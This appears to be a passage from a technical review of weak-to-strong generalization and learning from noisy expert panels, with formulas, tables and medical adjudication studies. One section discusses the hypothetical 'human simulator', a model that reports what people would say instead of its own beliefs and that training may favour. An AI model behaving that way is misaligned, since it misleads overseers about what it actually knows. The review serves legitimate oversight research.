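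Another test on the language tasks used label sets with the same accuracy but different kinds of mistake, and the students' results varied widely. When the wrong labels were on the longest questions, students learned the errors much faster than they learned a weak model's errors. When the wrong labels were random, students often kept improving throughout training. A supervisor's accuracy alone therefore does not predict how good its student will be.

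### The part of an error that a student cannot represent

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove a formula for the improvement when the answers are numbers. Let $t$ be the true answers, $w$ the supervisor's and $s$ the student's, and let $d(f,g)=E[(f(x)-g(x))^2]$ be the average squared difference between two sets of answers. Then

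$$d(s,t)\le d(w,t)-d(s,w)$$

The last term is the misfit, the error that remains after training the student to match its supervisor. The student improves on the supervisor by at least this amount.

The proof treats training as a search for the closest point. Among all the functions the student could learn, it picks the one nearest to the supervisor. Expanding the square gives

$$d(w,t)=d(s,t)+d(s,w)+2E[(t-s)(s-w)]$$

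The last term must be zero or positive, which gives the inequality. If it were negative, moving the student slightly towards the truth would bring it closer to the supervisor, but the student is already as close as it can get. The argument requires that the student can learn the true function and any mixture of two functions it can learn. A linear classifier on top of a fixed network meets the second condition.

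Suppose a pathologist scores lesions from 0 to 100. Her scores are 3 points too high for older patients and 3 too low for younger ones. They are also 4 points too high in the morning and 4 too low in the afternoon. If cases are split evenly by age and by time of day, and the two are independent, her mean squared error is $9+16=25$. A student given the patient's age but not the time of day learns the first error and averages out the second, so its mean squared error is 9 and its misfit is 16. If it were also given the time of day, it could copy her perfectly, and both misfit and improvement would be zero.

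Charikar and colleagues report that in their experiments the improvement matched the misfit almost exactly. But a large misfit is a good sign only if the student can learn the truth. A model that gives every lesion a score of 50 also fits the pathologist's scores badly. If the best function the student can learn is a distance $\varepsilon$ from the truth, the guarantee weakens by a term proportional to $\sqrt\varepsilon$. With scores between 0 and 1, if $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, then $\sqrt\varepsilon$ is 0.1, which could easily cancel the guaranteed improvement.

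*Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the result to a family of losses that includes cross-entropy, and therefore to classifiers. It also relaxes the condition about mixtures, but this adds an error term that shrinks as one combines more strong models.

Disagreement with the supervisor also limits how much a student can gain. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, measure all distances by KL divergence and show that

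$$|D(t,s)-D(t,w)|\le C\sqrt{D(w,s)}$$

where $D(w,s)$ is the divergence between supervisor and student, and $C$ is a constant. Training on the supervisor's labels reduces $D(w,s)$, so the longer it succeeds, the less room the student has to be better (or worse) than its supervisor. Since Yao and colleagues give no value for $C$, the formula does not show when to stop.

### Correction from neighbouring cases

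The misfit formula does not explain why a student would have trouble fitting wrong labels in particular. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) give a reason in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. If a wrongly labelled case has many correctly labelled neighbours, and the student tends to give similar cases the same answer, it cannot copy the mistake without also getting the neighbours wrong, which would raise its training loss.

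They measure how well the two kinds of case connect with a number $c$. If a large enough group makes up 40% of the correctly labelled cases in a class, for example, its neighbours must include at least $40c$% of the wrongly labelled ones. Let $\alpha$ be the share of wrong labels in the class. For a student that always treats neighbours alike, and that fits the labels well enough,

$$\text{student's error}\le\text{its disagreement with the labels}+\alpha\Big(1-\frac32c\Big)$$

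If there is no connection, $c$ is zero, and the formula implies only that the two kinds of error can add up. When $c$ exceeds two thirds, the last term is negative, and the student can be more accurate than its labels.

Lang and colleagues tested this on film reviews with a crude supervisor. It labelled a review positive if "incredible" occurred more often than "horrible", negative if it occurred less often, and gave no label if the counts were equal. A student that only counts words could copy this rule by putting all its weight on those two words, and would gain nothing. The researchers instead trained a linear classifier on a pretrained network's representation of each review. The table covers only the reviews that the rule labelled, and the bound comes from a slightly tighter version of the formula.

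| True class | Labels wrong | $c$ | Student disagrees with labels | Bound on student's error | Student wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 11% | 0.85 | 12% | 5% | 4% |
| Positive | 33% | 0.50 | 29% | 37% | 35% |

The student corrected most of the mistakes on negative reviews but, on balance, none on positive ones. The formula predicted this difference, but estimating $c$ requires knowing which labels are wrong, so it can't be done for a panel whose mistakes are unknown.

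The student can also learn to label unlabelled cases from their labelled neighbours. On reviews that the rule had not labelled, the student was wrong on 16% of the negative ones and 29% of the positive ones, much better than guessing. It is less clear how far this generalization extends. In a chess experiment by Burns and colleagues, models trained on correct solutions to easy puzzles often improved on somewhat harder ones, but on the hardest puzzles they did the same as before training or slightly worse.

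*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) shows how a student can learn something that its supervisor cannot. Of the artificial images in the study, 40% contain only easy signs of the right answer, 30% only hard signs, and 30% both. The supervisor can use only the easy signs, so it guesses on the images that have only hard ones and is right on about 85% of all images. But it correctly labels the images that have both kinds, and from these the student can learn what the hard signs mean. A model might learn in the same way from a slide that shows a textbook feature of DCIS together with a subtler one.

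With 75 training images, the student stayed near its supervisor's accuracy, and with 2,000 it did better. With 20,000, it became almost perfect early in training, then fell back to about the supervisor's level as it fit the wrong labels. Oh and colleagues prove that the early phase occurs and that, during it, the student gives the right answer even on training images with wrong labels. They observed the later decline but did not prove it. On altered pictures of handwritten digits, the student's advantage was 2.4 points with 1,000 images and 0.7 with 2,500, but it varied so much between runs that this drop may be due to chance.

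### Inherited confidence and rewritten labels

Students can inherit misplaced confidence as well as wrong answers. For two possible answers, the formula of Yao and colleagues implies that the student's calibration error differs from its supervisor's by at most $\sqrt{1-e^{-D(w,s)}}$, where $D(w,s)$ is the divergence between the two models. If the supervisor's calibration error is 0.15 and the divergence is 0.001, the student's error must lie between 0.12 and 0.18. At a divergence of 0.1, the limit is 0.31, which excludes very little. When Yao and colleagues tested language models with up to about 1.5 billion parameters, larger students tended to be worse calibrated, so a stronger student does not automatically correct an overconfident supervisor.

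A possible remedy is to let the strong model rewrite the labels before it trains on them. In label refinement, the strong model sees some cases with weak labels in its prompt and then produces a new label for each training case. Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, analyse this by treating a pretrained model as a mixture of several ways of answering, such as different personas. The refined labels then follow

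$$q(y|x)=\sum_k p(y|x,k)\,\hat q(k|x)$$

where $p(y|x,k)$ is how the strong model answers in way $k$, and $\hat q(k|x)$ is the weight it gives to that way after seeing the weak labels.

Suppose the model can answer in two ways and starts with 20% weight on the one its users want. If the weak labels are nine times as probable under that way as under the other, the weight on it rises to $1.8/(1.8+0.8)=69\%$, and the remaining 31% of the refined labels still come from the unwanted way. Somerstep and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, neither refinement nor direct training on weak labels generally reaches the right target, even with unlimited data.

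An idealised method does reach it by identifying the strong model's and the supervisor's ways of answering separately, matching them, and combining the supervisor's weights with the strong model's answers. In a small test, GPT-4o-mini had to learn a persona from weaker models. Direct training made its answers less accurate, and refinement transferred the persona only partly. A rough version of the idealised method avoided both problems.

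Even this method takes its weights from the supervisor. If a panel consistently applies a mistaken textbook rule that the strong model knows as one way of answering, the method will correctly identify the rule and reproduce the panel's errors.

### Why a capable model may copy experts' misconceptions

Experts' slips are much like random flips, but a shared misconception usually follows a rule, such as reading a certain feature as a sign of malignancy. Suppose that the 200 misleading cases on the invented panel all have such a feature. The table compares two students, each trained on plenty of cases with vote shares as targets. Both can detect the signs that determine the right answer, but only one can detect the misleading feature.

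| | Does not notice the feature | Notices the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the right answer, 700 cases with independent errors | 69% | 80% |
| Probability of the right answer, 200 cases with the misconception | 69% | 30% |
| Most probable answers right, of 900 | 900 | 700 |

The less perceptive student does better because it cannot tell the misleading cases from the rest, so the correct votes on the 700 outweigh the wrong ones on the 200. The more perceptive student learns to recognize exactly which cases the experts get wrong, and copies their errors on those cases.

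This is the opposite of the finding that larger students copy fewer errors. A small language model makes many of its mistakes because it lacks something the large model has, and the large model may have no simple feature that predicts them. Experts, by contrast, publish their criteria and argue about them in print, and a language model's training data probably includes some of those arguments.

Burns and colleagues connect this with a worry from *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a 2021 theoretical report by Paul Christiano and others. A model trained on human answers might become what the report calls a human simulator, which predicts what a person would say instead of reporting what it believes itself. A human simulator and a model that reports its own beliefs give the same answers wherever people are right, so labels on those cases cannot distinguish them.

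Labels on cases where people are wrong favour the simulator, which predicts the panel's majority even when the majority holds a misconception. On the invented panel, it matches the majority label on about 826 of the 900 answerable cases, compared with 692 for a model that is always right. If each model's confidence is set to fit the labels as well as possible, with the truthful model equally confident on every case, the cross-entropy loss is 0.27 for the simulator and 0.54 for the truthful model. Training that only minimises this loss would therefore favour the simulator.

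### Whether the experiments understate the problem

Burns and colleagues name two differences between their experiments and human supervision that could make their results too optimistic. They call the first imitation saliency. Their student models learned to predict human text in pretraining, but not the outputs of small language models. A future model may already have an internal representation of what people would say, which would make a human supervisor much easier to imitate than a small model.

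In an extreme test, every question included a sentence that stated the supervisor's answer and asked what the student thought, so the student could copy the supervisor just by repeating that answer. Average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002 with plain training, and from about 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence loss, with an uncertainty of 0.108 on the latter figure. Some tasks still showed a clear gain with the confidence loss.

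If fine-tuning mostly brings out what a model has already learned, it may bring out the truth more easily than the panel's mistakes, because the truth also helps predict many other things. The copying measurements support this for small supervisors, and the repeated-answer test makes copying easier than it is in practice, where cases do not arrive with the expert's verdict attached. But the students' resistance to errors largely disappeared in that test, even though they had the same knowledge as before, so that resistance was not a general preference for the truth.

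The second difference is pretraining leakage. The students had probably already read good human answers to similar questions. If no pathologist has ever worked out which borderline lesions are dangerous, a model could have learned this only by inferring it from other data, and such knowledge may be harder to bring out.

The AlexNet experiment partly answers this concern. Its student models had learned from unlabelled pictures, so leaked labels cannot explain why they beat their supervisor. But pictures of dogs look more like one another than like pictures of cars, so a network can form such categories from the pictures alone. Dangerous lesions may not look as different from harmless ones.

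Burns and colleagues suggest checking whether the results hold when people are the weak supervisors, for example by having third graders label data for the strongest current models. Language models have probably read enough about children's mistakes to predict many of them, so this would test imitation saliency much more directly than using a small language model as the supervisor.

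## Learning from several weak supervisors and from the cases they agree on

A student model with one supervisor can check that supervisor's labels only against what it has already learned. With several supervisors, it can also use the differences between them, for example by following whichever supervisor specializes in a case's field or by learning only from cases on which they agree. Most experiments on this use small models in place of human experts, as in the single-supervisor design.

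### Sending each case to a specialist

In *Co-Supervised Learning*, Liu and Alahi (2024) replaced a single weak supervisor with a group of specialists. The task was to sort photographs from the standard ImageNet collection into 1,000 categories. One generalist version of AlexNet covered every category, two specialists covered 500 each, four covered 250 each, and eight covered 125 each.

Nobody told the student which specialist a photograph belonged to, so the program relied on the student's own guess. It first trained the student on the generalist's labels. For each case $x$ on which the student currently answered $\hat y$, it then chose the specialist

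$$\hat z=\arg\max_z\; p(z\mid x)\,p(\hat y\mid x,z)$$

Here $p(z|x)$ is the probability that the case falls in specialist $z$'s field, and $p(\hat y|x,z)$ is the probability that this specialist assigns to the student's answer. The student trained on the chosen specialists' labels, and the program repeated the process with narrower specialists.

The student can learn something new this way because it only has to recognise which field a photograph belongs to. If it mistakes one breed of dog for another, it still sends the photograph to the dog specialist, which may identify the breed correctly. But if it mistakes the dog for a cushion, the label must be wrong, because the furniture specialist cannot answer "dog". To limit such errors, the program dropped labels that were too far from the student's own answers, though this also drops correct labels where the student is badly wrong.

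When someone who knew the right answers assigned the photographs to specialists, each doubling of the number of specialists raised the group's accuracy by more than five percentage points. The student's own assignments achieved about two thirds of that gain. Liu and Alahi report that eight specialists with the filter produced a PGR more than 15% higher than the generalist alone. The specialists' fields did not overlap in these tests, and Liu and Alahi say it is unclear whether the results carry over from images to language.

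### Learning the weights while training the student

Experts can also differ in how well they handle unfamiliar material, such as scans from a new machine. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* finds that plain training on a supervisor's labels often fails when the material is unfamiliar to the supervisor. In one test, AlexNet labelled pictures that had been corrupted in one of 19 ways it had not seen in training, and the student trained on those labels did worse than AlexNet on 11 of the 19 types.

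The paper's method, RAVEN, learns how much to trust each supervisor while it trains the student. With $g_j(x)$ for supervisor $j$'s distribution and $m(x)$ for the student's, the loss is

$$H\Big(\sum_j w_j\,g_j(x),\;m(x)\Big),\qquad \sum_j w_j=1$$

RAVEN starts with equal weights for all supervisors and trains the student only on cases where they all agree. It then uses all cases and alternates between updating the student and updating the weights, both to reduce the same loss. Dawid and Skene's method also alternates between two steps, but it evaluates experts only by comparing their verdicts with one another, whereas RAVEN compares them with a student that has its own knowledge.

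The table shows accuracy on three collections of images from new places or times. The supervisors were three AlexNets, and the student was a linear classifier on top of a stronger, frozen network.

| Images | One supervisor | Student, one supervisor | Student, three with equal weights | Student, three with learned weights | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife, new camera locations | 43.8% | 46.8% | 49.4% | 52.8% | 94.8% |
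| Tissue slides, new hospitals | 66.9% | 67.8% | 72.2% | 73.7% | 97.9% |
| Satellite images, new years | 26.2% | 25.7% | 27.5% | 29.5% | 59.7% |

Learning the weights added between 1.5 and 3.4 percentage points. The paper's headline figure of 55% is a relative improvement in average PGR, from 0.10 to 0.16, so most of the gap remained. A student with 70 billion parameters, whose supervisors were trained on Indian medical exam questions, scored 27.7% on American ones, compared with 27.6% for plain training on one supervisor and a ceiling of 36.4%.

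The student usually gave the most weight to the most accurate supervisor, even though it never saw a true label. But in most of the experiments the supervisors were copies of one network trained from different random starts, which, according to the paper, may not capture the diversity of human annotators. Adjusting the weights to reduce the loss also favours labels the student can easily reproduce, including those produced by a misconception that follows a simple rule.

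### Why the most accurate supervisor may be a worse teacher

Most weighting methods are designed to find the most accurate supervisors. Li and Cai show that a student can do better with a less accurate one, because the student does not copy all of its supervisor's errors.

The pathologist whose lesion scores varied with the patient's age and the time of day had a mean squared error of 25. A student that did not know the time of day copied only 9 of that. Suppose a colleague's only error is to score older patients 4 points too high and younger ones 4 points too low. The colleague is more accurate, with a mean squared error of 16, but the student copies all of it.

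For a student that finds the closest function it can represent, Li and Cai give an exact formula. If $\tilde e_j(x)$ is the part of supervisor $j$'s error that the student can represent, and $A$ is the error that the student would have even with true labels, a student trained on the weighted average of the supervisors' answers has the mean squared error

$$R(w)=A+E\Big[\Big(\sum_j w_j\,\tilde e_j(x)\Big)^2\Big]$$

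Weights chosen to suit the supervisors' full errors can make the second term any number of times larger than necessary.

The parts $\tilde e_j$ depend on the truth, so one cannot compute them from unlabelled cases. Li and Cai prove this with an example of two possible worlds. Each case has three independent features $u$, $z$ and $v$, which are $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The student can use $u$ and $z$ but not $v$. The supervisors answer

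$$g_1=2u+z+v,\qquad g_2=-2u+z-v$$

and the true answer is $\tfrac12u+v$ in world 1 and $-\tfrac12u-v$ in world 2. If supervisor 1 has weight $w$, the student learns $2(2w-1)u+z$. In world 1 the coefficient of $u$ should be $\tfrac12$, which gives $w=\tfrac58$. In world 2 it should be $-\tfrac12$, which gives $w=\tfrac38$.

| Mean squared error | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor 1 / a student trained on it alone | 3.25 / 4.25 | 11.25 / 8.25 |
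| Supervisor 2 / a student trained on it alone | 11.25 / 8.25 | 3.25 / 4.25 |
| Student with weights 5/8 and 3/8 | 2 | 3 |
| Student with weights 3/8 and 5/8 | 3 | 2 |
| Student with equal weights | 2.25 | 2.25 |

The features and the supervisors' answers are the same in both worlds, so no amount of unlabelled data can show which weights are right. A rule that selected the weights whose labels the student could fit best, as RAVEN does with a different loss, would choose equal weights in both worlds, because the supervisors' average is then $z$, which the student can reproduce perfectly.

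Label accuracy is a poor guide in this example, even for someone who knows the truth. In world 1, weights of 0.7 and 0.3 give the most accurate combined labels but would leave the student with an error of 2.09 instead of 2. The student's improvement over its supervisor is an even worse guide. A student of supervisor 2 improves on its supervisor by 3 there, while a student of supervisor 1 does worse than its supervisor by 1, yet supervisor 1's student ends up with half the error of supervisor 2's student.

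A few true labels can provide the missing information. The two worlds differ in the average product of the true answer and $u$, which is $\tfrac12$ in world 1 and $-\tfrac12$ in world 2. With 16 labelled cases the standard error of this average is 0.25, so the two values are easy to tell apart. (If these were known to be the only two possible worlds, one exact label would be enough.) For $m$ supervisors at most $m-1$ such averages are missing, however many features the student uses. Li and Cai prove that choosing weights from $n$ true labels adds no more than

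$$\frac{(m-1)\,V}{n}$$

to the student's mean squared error on average, where $V$ is an upper limit on the mean square of the true labels. With five supervisors, answers between $-1$ and $1$, and 100 true labels, that is 0.04. This assumes enough unlabelled data to know everything else exactly.

The results apply to squared loss and to a linear learner that treats all supervisors' labels the same way, such as a linear classifier on a frozen network with fixed settings. Fine-tuning a whole language model does not meet these conditions. All the experiments are synthetic. In one simulated group of supervisors, the rank correlation between a supervisor's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.34 when the errors were structured and 0.70 when they were spread evenly. Li and Cai leave open how often real supervisors make structured errors like these.

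*Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) found that a student language model's gain depends on how well its supervisor's knowledge complements its own, as well as on the supervisor's accuracy. Even an accurate supervisor cannot correct the mistakes it shares with the student.

### Leaving out the labels nobody trusts

Instead of weighting supervisors, one can drop the cases on which their labels look unreliable. The student then has to learn a rule from the remaining cases and apply it to the ones that split the panel. Researchers call this easy-to-hard generalization, and two papers from 2024 led many to hope it would work. Hase and colleagues argued in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* that language models trained on easy questions often do almost as well on hard questions as models trained on hard questions. Sun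 and colleagues trained models to judge solutions to easy mathematics problems, then used them to judge solutions to harder ones.

Agreement between supervisors is the simplest sign of a reliable label, but filtering by it has had mixed results. In the experiments with RAVEN's images, a student trained only on unanimous cases averaged 50.1% accuracy, and one trained on all cases with equal weights averaged 49.8%.

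Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, compared filters on multiple-choice questions about general knowledge and science, with every filter keeping the same number of cases. One filter kept the cases on which two weak supervisors agreed. Their own method, a trust function, is a small network that takes the supervisor's internal activations at the end of its answer as input and estimates the probability that the answer is right. They trained it on questions with known answers from one collection and applied it to five other collections.

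| Student | Before training | Unfiltered labels | Two supervisors agree | Trust function | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2, 13 billion parameters | 73.8% | 74.7% | 76.7% | 80.9% | 81.2% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 72.0% | 78.5% | 77.2% | 80.0% | 80.6% |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 79.4% | 86.0% | 85.1% | 87.1% | 87.0% |

Filtering labels by agreement helped the larger OLMo2 students but left the three largest Qwen3 students about one point worse than training on unfiltered labels. Nearly every student trained on labels selected by the trust function performed close to the level reached with true labels. About 98% of the labels it kept were right, although the supervisors answered only about half of the test questions correctly.

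The students were already much better than their supervisors before training, so PGR would make every method look good. For the largest Qwen3 student, whose supervisor scored 52.6%, even unfiltered labels give a PGR of 0.97. Uzunoğlu and colleagues instead measure each method's improvement as a percentage of the improvement from training on true labels. Unfiltered labels achieve 87% and the trust function achieves 101%.

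In chess puzzles, the largest Qwen3 student solved 44.1% when trained on the trust function's labels and 39.9% when trained on the same number of true labels. The trust function favours easier puzzles, but when the researchers trained the student on randomly chosen supervisor labels for puzzles with the same mix of difficulty, it solved only 35.9%, fewer than with no filter. The advantage for large students therefore did not come from easier puzzles alone. Some of it came from good moves that are marked wrong under the official solutions, since replacing these moves with the official ones lowered the score slightly, to 43.6%.

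A trust function needs known answers from a similar task, and it works less well when the task's format changes. A program also can't read a pathologist's internal activations, so it would have to rely on outward signs, such as stated confidence or written reasons. These experiments did not test those signs on people.

A small set of known answers can at least show how strict a filter has to be. If $n$ labels pass a given trust threshold and a share $\hat r$ of them is wrong, then with probability $1-\delta$ the true share of wrong labels is at most

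$$\hat r+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

For example, if 3% of 300 checked labels are wrong, the limit at 95% confidence is about 10%. Uzunoğlu and colleagues used this rule with a limit of 10%, and it kept only 16% of the cases. The guarantee holds for a threshold fixed in advance and weakens if one picks the best of many thresholds after trying them.

### Splits with agreed neighbours

Dropping every case on which the supervisors disagree also drops those that the student could have resolved by comparing them with similar cases. *DC-W2S* (Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a case's neighbours as well as the supervisors' agreement. The student learned to judge single steps of reasoning about biological questions, such as whether switching off one gene in a type of cell affects another gene. The supervisors were language models. Some judged the step directly, others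 tried to complete the reasoning from that point, and a majority vote produced the label.

The program measures how well the supervisors agree on a step and how well they agree, on average, on the 20 most similar steps. These two measures divide the steps into four groups.

| | Neighbours mostly agreed | Neighbours mostly disputed |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisors agree on the step | Best group to train on alone | Helps on some tasks when added to the first group |
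| Supervisors disagree on the step | Poor alone, useful when added to the first group | Mostly noise, with some hard but correct labels |

The researchers used the student to choose the best of eight answers about a type of cell absent from its training data. The student reached an F1 score of 64.0 when trained on all the labels. It scored nearly the same when trained on only the 62% of labels from steps where both the supervisors and the neighbourhood agreed. Adding steps where the supervisors disagreed but the neighbourhood agreed improved results on new cells, which suggests that some disputed steps contain information that the agreed ones lack.

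The best selection balanced the four groups rather than favouring the reasoning chains with the most agreement. With 100,000 chains chosen this way, the F1 score was about 64.5, slightly better than with all 351,000. However, the supervisors knew the true final answer when they judged each step, so their majority vote carried information that a panel of experts without access to that answer would not have. Chan and colleagues do not show how the groups would perform without this information.

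### Choosing consistent answers without any labels

A strong model can also do without supervisors and look for answers that fit together. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, search for a set of labels in which the pretrained model can predict each label from all the others. For a set $D$ of cases $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, the score is

$$U(D)=\alpha\sum_i\ln P\big(y_i\mid x_i,\;D\setminus(x_i,y_i)\big)-I(D)$$

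where $I(D)$ counts contradictions, such as two different answers to one question that are both marked true, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms. The second term is needed because giving every case the same label would also make the labels easy to predict.

The program starts with eight random labels. It then repeatedly picks a case, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given the other labels, and repairs any contradictions this causes. If the score rises, it keeps the change. Otherwise, it keeps the change with a probability that shrinks as the search goes on. Finally, it fine-tunes the model on the resulting labels.

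| Task | Consistent labels, no supervision | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a school mathematics problem correct? | 77.0% | 78.1% with true labels |
| Is this answer true, on questions that invite common misconceptions? | 90.9% | 92.0% with true labels |
| Which of two chatbot replies is better? | 68.0% | 65.5% with human labels |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 79.7% | 80.5% with true labels |

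Five people who tried the blog task were right 60% of the time, so the method brought out an ability that they lacked and could not have taught. On the chatbot task, the correct answer is the majority vote of four people, while each human training label came from one person. The model's advantage there is that it predicted a small panel's majority vote better than a model trained on single verdicts did.

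The questions about misconceptions are the most relevant to expert panels. The model rejected popular errors without human labels, but people had already corrected these errors in print, and its training data probably included the corrections. The data may also have included the test questions, although Wen and colleagues give reasons to doubt that this explains their results.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theory of why such methods can work. It treats the pretrained model as a set of prior assumptions, so the most coherent labels are the ones that can be described most briefly given those assumptions. On this theory, the method finds the truth only if the truth is the most natural way for the model to sort the cases. When Wen and colleagues used an unnatural rule, defining the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, the method did no better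 than guessing.

If textbooks apply a profession's mistaken rule consistently, a model can predict each label from the others as easily as if the rule were correct, so the score does not favour the correct rule. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) tested methods of this kind, along with easy-to-hard methods, on data with conspicuous features unrelated to truth, which misled all of the methods. Combining several predictors helped against some features but did not solve the problem, and the paper concludes that earlier tests on tidier data may have been too optimistic.

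### When a unanimous panel is wrong

Filtering by agreement has the same weakness, and the invented panel shows how large it can be. If each expert is right with probability $p$ on some kind of case, then the labels on which all five agree are right with probability

$$\frac{p^5}{p^5+(1-p)^5}$$

This is the formula for sampling at a temperature of 0.2, so keeping only unanimous cases makes the panel's leading answer on each kind of case more certain, whether that answer is right or wrong.

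| | Majority labels on all cases | Unanimous cases only |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable cases | 900 | 264 |
| Labels right | 77% | 87% |
| Labels right, cases with independent errors | 94% | 99.9% |
| Labels right, cases with the common misconception | 16% | 1.4% |

The labels improve overall, but almost every unanimous label on a misleading case is wrong. A student that can recognise these cases learns the misconception with near certainty. It would then match 263 of the 264 unanimous labels but be right on only 67% of the answerable 3–2 splits. The misconception affects a third of those splits and only 13% of the unanimous cases, so performance on agreed cases is a poor predictor of performance on disputed ones.

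Even when every unanimous label is right, the agreed cases may not include the examples the student needs. The pathologists who disagreed about loss of polarity, for example, would agree mainly on slides where other signs make the diagnosis clear, so a student trained on those slides could learn to ignore polarity.

*SalamandraTA at WMT 2026 Terminology Shared Task* (2026) measured the effect of leaving out hard cases in machine translation. A model trained only on easy examples translated 78.7% of technical terms correctly, compared with 89.9% for a model trained on the same number of hard examples. Both sets had passed the same quality checks. A training set with one quarter hard examples produced 71% of the gain, so a moderate number of hard cases may be enough if their labels are reliable. With a divided panel, though, the hard cases have the least reliable labels.

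Checking labels against known answers can reveal both problems if the checked cases include unanimous ones. Of 30 answerable cases drawn at random from the invented panel's unanimous verdicts, about four would have the wrong label, nearly always because of the misconception. Checking only the cases that split the panel would leave those errors in the training set.

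## Training on the verdict of a better-informed panel

Few borderline cases have known answers, but a panel can usually improve on its first verdicts. A pathologist who spends a minute on a slide may change her mind after ten minutes, after seeing another stain, or after a colleague points out something she missed. A model can therefore learn to predict what experts would conclude after that extra effort, instead of their first verdicts.

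Careful verdicts are expensive, so one can combine a few of them with many quick ones:

- Experts give quick verdicts on a large number of cases.
- On a small random sample of those cases, experts also give careful verdicts, with more time, more facts, discussion or assistance.
- A program learns from the sample how the careful verdict depends on the quick verdicts and on the features of the case.
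- The program predicts the careful verdict for all the other cases, and the model trains on these predictions.

Let $v$ be the quick verdicts on case $x$, and $r(y|x,v)$ the predicted probability that the careful verdict would be $y$. This probability is the soft label. A model that sees only the case learns its average,

$$m(y|x)=\sum_v P(v|x)\,r(y|x,v)$$

which is the probability that careful experts would answer $y$. The loss is the same as before, so the model still copies any mistake that survives the extra effort.

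On the invented panel, careful verdicts on 100 random cases could replace the known answers used earlier to correct the misconception. If careful experts got 17 of the 20 or so misleading cases right, a program that can recognise such cases would learn to reverse the majority's quick verdict on the other 180 misleading cases.

### Discussion in eye screening

In medicine, the extra effort is often adjudication, in which experts discuss a case they disagree on until they reach agreement, or a senior colleague decides it. Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, applied adjudication to diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can blind people with diabetes. Doctors grade it from photographs as absent, mild, moderate, severe or proliferative. Three retina specialists graded 1,813 photographs separately, then discussed each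 one they had disagreed on until all three gave it the same grade.

The consensus differed from the specialists' original majority on 113 photographs and was more severe on 97 of them. The table uses the consensus as the correct answer and shows how well others recognised moderate or worse disease.

| | Share of the 210 cases found | Share of the other 1,603 photographs cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Each retina specialist before discussion | 74–82% | 99% |
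| Majority of the three specialists | 88.1% | 99.4% |
| Majority of three other ophthalmologists | 83.8% | 98.1% |
| Trained model | 97.1% | 92.3% |

The vote missed 25 cases that the specialists recognised after discussion. The model missed six, but it raised 123 false alarms, compared with ten for the vote. Krause and colleagues set the model to be sensitive because it was meant for screening, and they judge that overall it performed about as well as one ophthalmologist or retina specialist.

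Another specialist reviewed the 193 photographs on which the ophthalmologists' majority vote differed from the consensus. In 36% of them, the ophthalmologists had missed a microaneurysm, a tiny bulge in a blood vessel. Another 20% involved artifacts, such as a speck of dust that looks like disease. Dust on a lens leaves the same mark on many photographs, so it can lead most of the graders to make the same error. A vote won't correct that error, but one colleague who recognises the dust can.

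The 3,737 adjudicated photographs available for developing the model amounted to 0.22% of its training collection. The researchers used them only to choose settings such as image resolution and network design, and left training on them to future work. The final model's AUC for moderate or worse disease was 0.986 against the consensus, compared with 0.942 for an earlier model, but the final model also had more training data, sharper images and a newer network. The researchers did not tune the same model on majority labels, so the experiment does not show how much the adjudicated grades contributed.

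A panel's vote can hide a model's progress. When the team raised the image resolution, the AUC for mild or worse disease rose from 0.952 to 0.984 measured against the consensus, but by only about 0.01 measured against the specialists' majority vote. That majority had called 58 of the 125 mild cases healthy, so anyone using its vote to choose between models might have kept the worse one.

### Which disagreements survive discussion

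Experts do not always reach a consensus. In *Understanding Expert Disagreement in Medical Data Analysis through Structured Adjudication* (2019), Schaekermann, Beaton and colleagues divided 36 sleep technologists into twelve panels of three. Each panel assigned a sleep stage to each 30-second window of one patient's overnight recording. The panels split on 4,543 of the 10,349 windows (44%). The experts then took turns reviewing those windows. They saw their colleagues' verdicts and reasons under pseudonyms, and had to cite a rule from the official guidelines for their own verdict.

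After each expert had taken one turn, 1,667 splits (37%) remained. All three experts agreed on 84% of the windows, up from 56%. The first expert in each panel could not respond to the reasons the others gave later, so another round might have resolved more splits.

Disagreement about what the recording showed was by far the best predictor of a lasting split. If only some of the experts cited slow brain waves, the odds that the split would remain were about 170 times as high, other things being equal. If the panel mixed more and less experienced members, the odds were only 1.8 times as high. The method itself produces some of this difference, because each guideline rule links certain features to a stage, so experts who reach different verdicts will usually have cited different features. Still, the result suggests that arguing about rules does not help much when two people see different things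 in the same signal.

Adjudication also reduced the share of the night that experts classified as REM sleep, a measure doctors use in diagnosis. But the recordings have no known correct answers, so the study measures agreement and cannot show that the revised verdicts were better.

An earlier experiment, *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement* (Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues, 2018), did have known answers for some of its cases. Crowd workers judged whether a sentence stated that a person had lived or died in a certain place. Workers who discussed their disagreements in a text chat became significantly more accurate on the 25 sentences with known answers. Those who only looked at the case again, or who saw how others had voted but could not talk to them, did not improve significantly. This suggests that workers improved because of the reasons they exchanged, though each of the two comparison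 conditions had only about 25 participants.

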